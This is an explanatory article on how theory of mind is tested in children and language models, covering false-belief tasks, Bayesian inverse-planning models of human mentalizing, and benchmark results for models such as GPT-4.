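# Do language models reason about other minds the way people do? Tests that look past the answers

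## What does a theory-of-mind test ask, and what does it leave unseen?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to someone and use them to predict or explain what that person does. In an example from OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a woman searches through her purse, and an onlooker concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Psychologists have tested children for this ability since the early 1980s. More recently, researchers have rewritten the same tests as short texts and given them to large language models, which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many models pass many of these tests, but it is harder to study whether they reach their answers the way people do.

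The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. In Leslie's (2000) version, Sally puts her marble in a basket, covers it and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must then say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and Leslie points out that reaching it properly requires considering both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. This is a false-belief task, meaning a test of what a character will think or do when the character's belief no longer matches the facts.

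The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If Anne had never touched the marble, "the basket" would still be right, but a child could give that answer just by naming the place where the marble is. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, make the same point about any prediction of where someone will search. If the food really is in the basket, the observer needs only the food's location. Once Anne has moved the marble, a child who goes by its real location will say "the box", and a child who goes by Sally's belief will say "the basket". Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the object is now and where the character first put it, to identify children who have lost track of the story.

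### Where the test comes from

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", a term Leslie (1994) credits them with coining. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videos of a human actor in a cage struggling to get at bananas. They froze the last five seconds of each video and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which a box weighed down with cement blocks was in the way.

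Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor. They also considered other ways she could have got the same score. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the video, but they could rule this out because every object appeared in every scene. She might have completed a sequence familiar from her own life, or picked what she would have done in the actor's place. They conceded that their first experiment could not decide between these last two explanations and their own.

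To solve this problem, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, commenting on the study in the same year, proposed giving the agent a false belief and seeing whether the animal predicts that the agent will do the wrong thing, as *True Belief Belies False Belief* (Hedger and Fabricius, 2011) summarises. His example was a puppet show in which Punch tosses a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children in the audience know that she has slipped out, and they "squeal in anticipatory delight". *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations* (Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett, 2016) notes that Dennett was looking for a natural reaction like this, and did not envision a test in which an adult questions the child.

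The version that caught on does ask the child questions. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about Maxi, whose chocolate is moved while he is out of the room. According to their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the two stories they heard, against 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, then adopted the puppet-play method to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. They simplified the story, and their version, with Sally and Anne, became the standard. The wording of the question still varies. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, found studies that asked where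 the character will look for the object, thinks it is, or will say it is.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Sarah's case already contains the difficulty that now surrounds language models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, state it precisely. Let $A$ be an action that someone observes, $M$ the mental state that a person infers from it, and $f$ the mental computation that leads the person from $A$ to $M$. A model receives the same $A$ and gives an answer $M'$ by way of its own computation $f'$. Behaviour matching means that $M = M'$: the model gives the same answers as people. Computation matching means that $f = f'$: the model reaches its answers by the same kind of process. (The Sally-Anne question runs in the other direction, from what Sally saw to what she will do, but the distinction carries over.)

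Hu and colleagues use multiplication as an example. Suppose a program stores only a table of number pairs and their products. Whenever it gets a pair wrong, it adds that pair and the correct product to the table. If only a limited set of numbers ever comes up, it will eventually answer every question correctly. It will then give the same products as people, but it won't have learned to multiply, since it only looks answers up. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes use lookup tables too, so whether the program works as people do depends on which procedure people use for the problem in question.

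A second example is the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a participant's forehead and watches whether the participant, on seeing the reflection, reaches for the forehead or for the mirror. An engineer could program a robot to pass by having it raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. This wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, because it has only that rule. The test is still useful for children, who are very unlikely to have that exact rule built in. What we can infer from a pass depends on the shortcuts available to the test-taker, and a language model's shortcuts may differ a good deal from a four-year-old's.

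So when researchers say that a model "has" theory of mind, Hu and colleagues find three claims they might be making, each containing the one before:

- The model's answers match people's on tasks that call for attributing mental states.
- The model also uses the computations that people use, whatever those turn out to be.
- Those shared computations are also theory-like: they consist of a model of how mental states produce actions, which the reasoner runs backwards to get from an action to the mental state behind it.

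The strictest claim is partly about human beings, and psychologists dispute it. Some think that people simulate others by running their own decision-making, or read mental states fairly directly from visible features. If so, a language model could compute exactly as people do and still lack theory of mind in the strictest sense, because people would lack it too. Hu and colleagues want evaluations to target computations. One practical reason is that theory of mind shows up in too many kinds of behaviour for anyone to write a test for each, just as a teacher couldn't check multiplication by setting every possible problem.

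A correct answer also doesn't show whether the test-taker would have considered Sally's mind unprompted. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into two steps. The reasoner first decides whether anyone's mental states matter and how deeply to nest them (what Sally thinks, or what Anne thinks Sally thinks), then draws the inference. Asking where Sally will look settles the first step for the test-taker. Real situations seldom provide such a prompt, and Dennett's squealing children didn't have one.

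### How a transformer turns a story into an answer

To compare computations, we need to know roughly what happens in a language model between the story and the word "basket". Almost all current models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model then repeatedly updates this vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens the residual stream to a memory with addresses, because different components of the model can use different parts of it.

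The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer two sorts of component add something to them. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to a later one. Feed-forward networks transform the vector at one position without regard to the others. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) stresses that everything the components pass to one another, across layers and across positions, travels through the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update at each layer is a plain sum, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

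$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

In this formula, $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads add, and $m_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward network adds. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text ends with "Sally will look in the", the model's answer is "basket" if that word gets a higher probability than "box".

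Because each layer only adds to the stream, later components can use what earlier ones added. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a basic case in which a head in the first layer adds something to the stream, a head in the second layer uses it, and later layers use the result. In the Sally story, one head might mark the sentence about the move as something that happened in Sally's absence, and a later head might use that mark to retrieve "basket" instead of "box". But a head could also produce the same output by retrieving "basket" because it was the first container in the story. Researchers can look into this because the stream is a sum, which they can break down into the contribution of each component, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

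Attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at "basket" in the opening sentence cannot reflect Anne's later trick, and a question at the end cannot change the vectors at the words of the story. A network that answers correctly must therefore either record something like "Sally: basket" while it processes the story, or work out the answer from the stored events when it reads the question. People could also do either.

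### Three things that "internal reasoning" can mean

Writers on this subject use "internal reasoning" for several different things, and evidence about one of them may say little about another.

The most visible is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each written word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the chain can affect the answer. Once the text contains "Sally did not see the move", for example, attention heads can draw on it. But the chain is also output, and a sensible paragraph about what Sally saw can accompany an answer that the network reached in another way.

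Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer and word position. The probabilities for the next word can be calculated from them, but no entry in a vector is labeled "Sally's belief". Researchers therefore have to propose what to look for, and Hu and colleagues warn that this choice already depends on how they define theory of mind.

Finally, a researcher can infer a procedure from a pattern of answers, without examining the network or the brain. In child psychology, for example, Hedger and Fabricius defend the view that many four- and five-year-olds pass false-belief tasks by a simple rule: Maxi cannot see the chocolate, so he does not know where it is, and people who do not know get things wrong. With only two cupboards, the wrong one is the empty one, so the child answers correctly without attributing a false belief to Maxi. To detect the rule, they use a true-belief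 version, in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate and only then leaves. A child who tracks beliefs passes both versions. A child who follows the rule passes the false-belief version and fails the true-belief version, while one who simply names the chocolate's real location does the opposite.

In one study of this kind, which used a sponge that looked like a rock in place of the chocolate, 58% of the five-and-a-half-year-olds answered like belief trackers, 25% followed the see-and-know rule, 13% went by reality, and 4% failed both tasks. The researchers also sorted the children by how they justified their answers on the true-belief task, which put 54%, 29% and 17% in the same three groups. Hedger and Fabricius treat this as agreement between two methods, but part of that agreement was guaranteed because failing the true-belief task was enough to put a child in the see-and-know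 group under the second method. The 29% is just the earlier 25% plus the 4% who failed both. Perner and a colleague reported results against the account in 2003. Researchers can apply the same method to language models by choosing stories on which the candidate procedures disagree and checking which procedure predicts the whole set of answers.

### Belief transition, causal schema and cognitive fidelity

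Add one event to Sally's story. While she is still outside, a friend tells her what Anne has done.

| Event | Where the marble is | Where Sally thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves | basket | basket |
| Anne moves it while Sally is away | box | basket |
| A friend tells Sally about the move | box | box |

A belief transition is the change in the belief attributed to a character when the character sees, misses or is told something. Each step from one row to the next in the right-hand column is a belief transition. The correct transition can be no change at all, as with the event Sally misses, even though the world has changed. A belief can also change while the marble stays put, as it does after the friend's news.

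A causal schema is the structure a reasoner uses to link what an agent sees, believes, wants and does. In Sally's case, what she sees and hears determines her belief, and her belief and her desire for the marble together determine where she looks. The schema also covers cases outside the story. If Sally no longer wants the marble, her belief stays the same but she doesn't search for it. If she watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, her belief changes, and so does where she looks.

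Cognitive fidelity is how closely a model matches people in its process, as well as its answers, on the same task. Suppose one reader of the story keeps track of what Sally has seen and heard, while another names the first container in the text, or the last if somebody speaks to Sally. They give the same answer on every row of the table and differ only when Sally looks through the window, where the first reader says "box" and the second says "basket". If people reason like the first reader, the second has low fidelity, and adding a rule about windows would correct its answer but do little to improve its fidelity.

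Researchers have no accepted way to measure how closely $f$ and $f'$ match. Part of the difficulty, as Hu and colleagues note, is that it is unclear what it would mean for them to be the same when one is a pattern of activity spread over a network and the other may be a description in symbols. Anyone who wants a measure has to choose a level of description first. If the comparison is too fine, no transformer could match a brain, and if it covers only the final answers, it tests only whether behaviour matches. Belief transitions lie between these extremes. They are specific enough to tell the two readers apart, and comparing them does not require neurons and vectors to look alike.

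## How do people reason from what others see and do to what they believe?

Psychologists disagree about how people work out what someone else believes. The most precise proposal starts with the causal schema, in which perception leads to belief, and belief and desire lead to action. It adds that people also weigh how much effort each option would take. An observer who knows this structure can use it to predict someone's actions from what they see and want, or to infer what they believe and want from their actions.

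Forward prediction means predicting someone's action from their mental states, as the Sally-Anne task requires, while inverse inference means inferring the mental states behind an action, as with the woman searching through her purse. People often need both, because they can see part of what someone perceives and part of what that person does.

Inverse inference is harder, because any action has endless possible explanations. The woman might know that the purse is empty and want to look busy. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) describes the assumption that lets an observer narrow the explanations down, which is the principle of rationality: people act in ways that serve their desires, given their beliefs. The observer can then weigh the remaining explanations with Bayes' rule:

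$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief}) \, P(\text{belief})$$

Here $P(\text{belief})$, the prior, is how likely the observer thought it was, before seeing the action, that the person held the belief. The likelihood, $P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief})$, is how probable the action would be if the person held that belief. The observer multiplies the two for each possible belief and rescales the results so they add up to one.

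### A worked example

In this invented example, Anna has lost her keys, and an observer thinks it 30% likely that she believes they are in the study. She would go to the study with probability 0.9 if she believed this and 0.1 if she didn't, since she might go there for some other reason. Forward prediction therefore gives a 34% chance that she will go to the study (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). Then she does go, and the observer reasons backwards:

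$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{goes}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

Her walk raises the probability from 30% to about 79%. If she had gone somewhere else, the same calculation would have lowered it to about 5%.

Now suppose that Anna first glimpses the keys on the kitchen table, and the observer sees her do so. Before she has done anything, the observer might drop the 30% to 2%, allowing for the chance that she didn't take in what she saw. If she then goes to the study anyway, the 2% rises only to about 16%, and the observer will think she most likely went there for something else. The walk is as strong evidence as before, since it still multiplies the odds by nine, but the odds start much lower.

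The order of events matters too. If Anna goes to the study first and sees the keys in the kitchen on her way back, the observer can still think it 79% likely that she believed the keys were in the study when she set out, but be almost sure that she no longer believes it.

### Rewards minus costs

The example assumed the 0.9, but an observer needs some way to work out how probable an action is, given a belief. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people, from infancy on, assume that others choose whatever offers the greatest utility, meaning the expected reward minus the expected cost. For Anna, the reward is having her keys and the cost is the walk.

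Several experiments show that young children consider how hard something is to get when they judge what someone likes. In one, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, which it had chosen when distance made no difference. If they had only counted its choices, they would have concluded that it liked both equally.

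In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers to cookies and another liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

Children can also infer what someone knows in this way. Four-year-olds saw two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one puppet said "yuck". The children could tell that this puppet was the one that had never seen the fruits before. This experiment comes closest to belief attribution, since the others mainly concern preferences and abilities.

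Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that the naïve utility calculus describes how people *think* others act. Economists' utility theory often fails to predict what people do, just as intuitive physics is too simple to describe much of the physical world. Observers may still rely on the calculus, so evidence that people choose irrationally does not refute it.

### Testing the schema with food trucks

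Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) gave an early version of the Bayesian account in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains that inverse planning gets its name because it infers a goal from a plan, whereas planning produces a plan from a goal. Early versions assumed that the person being watched knew everything relevant about the world, so they could not account for false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, and they call the result Bayesian theory of mind.

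In one experiment, people watch an animation of a hungry student who leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. Campus has only two parking spots for food trucks. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People judge that he likes Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, even though the Mexican truck never appears.

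The model reaches the same conclusion by combining the parts of the schema. Let $S$ be the situation, $V$ what the student sees, $B_0$ and $B_1$ his beliefs before and after he sees it, $D$ his desires and $A$ his action. Then:

$$P(B_0, B_1, D, V, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid V, B_0)\; P(V \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S)$$

The formula, read from the right, starts with the observer's guess about the student's beliefs and desires and the situation. The observer then works out what the student can see from where he stands, how he would update his beliefs, and how likely his action would then be. To allow for imperfect choices, the model makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is its expected utility and $\beta$ controls how reliably the student picks the best option. Each step the student walks lowers the utility slightly. If Anna has only two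 rooms to choose from, a probability of 0.9 for one of them means that $\beta$ times the difference in utility is about 2.2. If a flight of stairs halved that difference, the probability would fall to 0.75.

For each of 73 scenarios, sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The scenarios varied the trucks, the layout, his starting point and his path. In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only the path of someone looking for a food cart, and inferred where three carts were. They knew which food he liked best and that either of his two favourite carts might be closed. If he sees the cart in the north, goes to look at the one in the west, and returns to the north, people infer that his favourite cart is in the west and closed, and that his second choice is in the north.

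Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings on scenarios the researchers had not used to fit the models.

| Model | Assumption | Desires, experiment 1 | Beliefs, experiment 1 | Cart locations, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The person sees, updates beliefs and plans, at a cost per step | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
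| TrueBelief | The person already knows the state of the world | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | Movement towards a place translates directly into a rating | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The TrueBelief and NoCost results are the most informative. Removing costs made the model almost useless for predicting belief ratings, even though costs are not beliefs. A long detour is evidence of what the student expected to find only if it was a burden to him.

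The MotionHeuristic results are less favourable to the full model. MotionHeuristic does not represent minds, yet it predicted people's belief judgments as well as the full model did in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues note that its predictions fell into two clusters, with little variation within either, and that it was the worst of the models at predicting desire judgments. It also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, where it did much worse than the full model. These are good reasons to prefer the full model overall, but some people may still have judged the student's beliefs directly from his movements.

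The model also fits people's desire ratings in less detail than a correlation of 0.91 suggests. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios were not reliably related to people's desire ratings, though they were still modestly related to the belief ratings (a partial correlation of 0.28). The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, so the results don't show how people explain behaviour that looks irrational.

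Baker and colleagues offer their model only as an account of what people compute, not of the steps they take, and this limit matters most for a comparison of processes. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a capacity computes, the algorithm that computes it, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Their program evaluates every combination of beliefs and desires at once. A person could instead start with no view of the student's beliefs, work out what he wants from his whole path, and then infer what he must have believed at the start. A later model, in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), infers the student's beliefs and favourite food from a single snapshot of him on his way. A close fit to people's ratings is therefore compatible with several algorithms.

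### Simulation and direct cues

Theory-theory is the idea that people rely on a tacit theory of how minds work. Its main philosophical rival is simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates simulation theory with a chess player predicting an opponent's next move. She imagines being in the opponent's position, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need general facts about how people decide, because she can use her own decision-making. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern version of simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its best-known defenders.

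Simulation theorists disagree about what counts as simulating. One proposal requires the observer's mental state to resemble the other person's. Susan Hurley objected that someone could use a very detailed theory of vision to produce a mental image much like what another person sees, and that this would be theory-theory. She argued that simulation means reusing the mechanism one uses for oneself. If she is right, researchers can't establish simulation by showing that two states resemble each other. They also have to find out what produced those states.

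The food-truck results are consistent with both theories. An observer could get $P(A \mid B_1, D)$ from a stored theory of how people choose, or by imagining having those beliefs and desires and working out what they would do themselves. The theories make different predictions when the observer and the other person differ. An observer who hates stairs and relies on simulation may overestimate how much stairs deter Anna, and more knowledge about people in general would not necessarily correct this. Heal doubts that experiments could settle the matter, because she thinks it is true a priori that simulation has a substantial role in understanding others. Goldman treats it as an ordinary empirical question.

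People may instead often skip the schema and infer mental states directly from visible cues. The psychologists Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants might follow a rule such as "people look for an object where they last saw it". This rule correctly predicts where Sally will look, but it fails if a friend tells her that Anna has moved the marble.

More recent evidence suggests that movement alone can't explain how adults interpret social scenes. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, had 200 people judge animations of two shapes moving among walls and objects. They compared these judgments with those of an inverse-planning model that includes a physics simulation, and of a neural network trained to label such scenes. In some animations, the shapes pulled the same object towards different corners. Because both shapes stayed attached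 to the object and moved with it, the network often labelled this as cooperation, and it never classified the relationship correctly. The inverse-planning model usually identified the conflict. But it identified the shapes' goals in these scenes only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people, so people were using something the model lacks. Because the study is about goals and relationships, it only indirectly supports inverse planning as an account of how people infer beliefs.

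### One system or two?

Reasoning about beliefs has to be fast enough for conversation and sport, and flexible enough for a jury deciding what a defendant knew. Apperly and Butterfill argued in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009) that no single process could do both. They proposed that people have an efficient but limited system from infancy, which tracks simple belief-like states, and later develop a flexible one that depends on language, memory and self-control.

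Apperly and Butterfill base this on an analogy with number. When 14-month-olds see one, two or three objects go into a box, they tend to search it that many times, but when they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults judging quantities at a glance are precise only up to about the same number, although they can count much further. Apperly and Butterfill call this kind of limit a signature limit, because researchers can use it to tell which system is at work. They expect the efficient system for beliefs to have its own limits. For example, it might register which objects somebody can see, but not how an object looks from that person's side.

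Apperly and Butterfill have good evidence that adults' deliberate reasoning about beliefs takes effort. It gets worse when a second task occupies working memory, and after some kinds of brain injury. As evidence for the efficient system in adults, Apperly and Butterfill cite an experiment in which participants reported how many objects they could see in a scene that also contained an avatar. Participants answered more slowly when the avatar could see fewer objects than they could, even in a block of 52 trials that never asked about the avatar's view. This suggests that they worked out its perspective without meaning to. However, the experiment tested reasoning about what others see, which is simpler than reasoning about what they believe.

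The evidence from young children has weakened since then. One finding that Apperly and Butterfill cite comes from a 2007 experiment by Victoria Southgate and colleagues, in which two-year-olds looked to where someone with a false belief was about to search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tried twice to reproduce this result, with 48 and then 78 children, and failed both times. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original films, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the toddlers looked to where the person was about to act. If the films don't get children to anticipate actions, they can't be used to test what children think about beliefs.

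The multi-lab study *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) tested something simpler, namely whether people look differently when watching someone who knows something than when watching someone who doesn't. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers' looking did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted. This supports the view that adults spontaneously track what others know, though it doesn't show that they track false beliefs in the same way.

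*Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) found that 16-month-olds attributed a belief to a newcomer who had no basis for it, as though beliefs did not belong to particular people. This may be a signature limit of an early system for tracking beliefs, but a simple rule about where people search could also produce the result.

### How people's own knowledge gets in the way

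Adults pass the Sally-Anne task easily, but finer measurements show that they don't fully set aside their own knowledge, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom showed this in 2007 with a story in which Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one used to be. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 34% on average, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the violin was in "another container", even though Vicki's belief was the same in both cases.

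In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven experiments and estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. They also questioned what the task measures. In one experiment, people rated the red container higher even when they knew the violin was in the purple one, which their knowledge of its location can't explain.

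Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, estimated the size of the effect at about 0.31 across three experiments with a similar task. In the largest, with 744 people, participants who knew where a ball was assigned 40% to its true location, compared with 29% for those who didn't know. They also tested whether the bias shrinks when the character is less like the participant, as it might if people project their own minds mainly onto similar others. In the largest experiment, the bias was about as large for a dog as for a person from the participants' own group, but adding data from an earlier German study produced a difference between human groups.

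More than one process could produce these averages. If everyone gave 15% weight to their own knowledge and 85% to an uninformed judgment, the average would rise from 29% to about 40%. It would rise by the same amount if 15% of participants named the ball's real location and nobody else had any bias. Ratings varied more among informed participants, with a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 23 among uninformed participants. They would have varied less if knowledge had swayed everyone equally, so its influence probably differed from person to person.

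The bias may also explain part of children's difficulty with false-belief tasks. According to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, younger children are as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task that doesn't require them to overcome their own knowledge. Some mistakes about beliefs may not be specific to reasoning about minds, since people also misjudge ordinary problems in which two causes compete to explain one effect.

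### Choosing a human schema

"The human schema" is therefore a set of competing hypotheses, and anyone who compares a language model with people has to say which one they are using. The hypotheses make the same prediction about Sally but differ on other cases. Suppose a pane of frosted glass hides the kitchen table from Anna, and she walks exactly as she did before. An observer who tracks what she can see will no longer assume that she knows where her keys are, while one who tracks only her movements will answer as before. The two-systems view predicts different limits for people's fast and considered responses, so researchers would have to compare the two to test it.

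Inverse planning also comes in many versions. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that automates it. The system has to propose a set of mental variables for each problem and adjust that set as it goes, since some questions call for beliefs and others only for goals. Researchers must also decide whether to compare a language model with an ideal reasoner or with actual people. Suppose a language model rates Vicki as slightly more likely to look where the violin really is than Bayesian theory of mind predicts. That is an error by the ideal reasoner's standard, but it could match the ratings of the people who took the test.

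## How well do language models now attribute beliefs?

The best language models now answer almost every question correctly about a short story in which one character misses one event. They make many more mistakes when people join and leave a conversation, when a question asks what one person thinks another believes about a third person's beliefs, or when the answer depends on what someone can see from another position. Most of these tests score models against an answer key, which compares them with an ideal reasoner more than with actual people. Some researchers also give the questions to people, but often to only a few.

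As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published results on these tests for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The most recent scores are for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models that researchers tested in September 2026.

### The first false-belief scores

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started much of the current debate with a 2023 preprint, which suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models without anyone aiming for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that, for the version published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks so that models could not have memorised them. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) reprints one of Kosinski's stories, in which a can in an Airbnb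 fridge is labelled "tuna" but contains sardines. Jill, a newly arrived guest, reads the label but can't see inside. The model has to say what Jill thinks is in the can.

Scores rose quickly from one model to the next. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) report in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* that, in an early version of the study, the original GPT-3 got 40% right, two later versions of it got 70% and 90%, and GPT-4 got 95%. In the published version, which used stricter scoring, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. To get credit for a task, a model had to answer eight versions of the story correctly, including some in which the character's belief is true. The comparison with children is loose because the data on children come from earlier studies that used different stories.

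Other researchers soon tested more than false beliefs. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave models and people five kinds of test. GPT-4 did about as well as people on false beliefs and better than people on irony and other non-literal language. It had trouble recognising faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. ToMBench, also from 2024, covers eight kinds of task. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about ten points lower on ToMBench than people, who scored 85.4%.

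Jones and colleagues ran six psychology experiments on people and on a version of GPT-3. In one, a character says it's cold in a room with a broken heater. The remark is less likely to be a request to turn on the heater if the character knows the heater is broken. The model matched people on several tasks but made systematic errors on others, especially when it had to infer what a speaker meant from what the speaker knew.

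The false-belief experiment in this set also shows how much a human score can depend on which participants are included. Each of 1,156 people read one story, and the researchers excluded the 513 who gave a wrong answer when asked where the object was at the start or the end. The remaining people are a fair standard for attentive readers, but a much higher standard than the average participant would set.

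### Predicting beliefs and inferring them from actions

Gandhi and colleagues built a test called BigToM to examine the links between what someone sees, believes, wants and does, one at a time. They wrote a story template with a slot for each of these and for an event that changes the situation, and had GPT-4 fill it in 200 times. They then made 25 versions of each story by including different combinations of its sentences, which gave them 5,000 test items.

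In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The model has to say which milk she believes is in the pitcher. Other versions ask what Noor will do next. In the inverse inference versions, the story describes what she does but not whether she saw the swap, and the model has to infer what she believes.

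The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when the story doesn't state Noor's original belief and the model gets no worked example. The last column matters most, because a model that overlooked the swap would pass every false-belief version.

| Given | To infer | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she sees | What she believes | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| What she sees | What she will do | 98% | 81% | 79% |
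| What she does | What she believes | 86% | 53% | 40% |

People also found inverse inference hard, getting 82% correct on true beliefs and 72% on false ones. Gandhi and colleagues think this is because the stories leave doubt about what the character noticed. The four other models in their main comparison did much worse than GPT-4 and usually picked the wrong belief.

The participants had seen an example before they started, so Gandhi and colleagues think it is fairer to give the model one too. With an example, GPT-4 got both versions right 98% of the time when predicting actions, but only 53% of the time when inferring beliefs from actions. In this inverse task, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 53% without the example to 85% with it, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 86% to 68%. The example was a false-belief story, so it may simply have made GPT-4 more likely to answer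 that a belief was false.

Testing GPT-4 on stories it wrote is less circular than it might seem, because writing a plausible sentence for each slot is easier than recovering a missing one. GPT-4 also scored about the same on stories written by Claude 2.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated stories with a program instead of using a fixed set. The program, ExploreToM, builds each story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something. After each action, it updates a record of where everything is and who knows about it, so it can work out the right answers without a language model.

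The program then looks for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It gives each unfinished story $s$ a score and prefers to extend the stories with the lowest scores:

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and $h(s)$ is lower when random continuations of the story are more likely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as a certain number of characters. If a model answers 80% of the questions about one opening correctly and 40% about another, and the two are equally likely to meet the requirements, the program will continue with the second.

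In one example, Beth salts an apple while Diane secretly watches. A first-order question concerns one person's belief or knowledge, such as whether Anne knows that the apple is salted. A second-order question would be whether Anne thinks that Charles knows it is salted.

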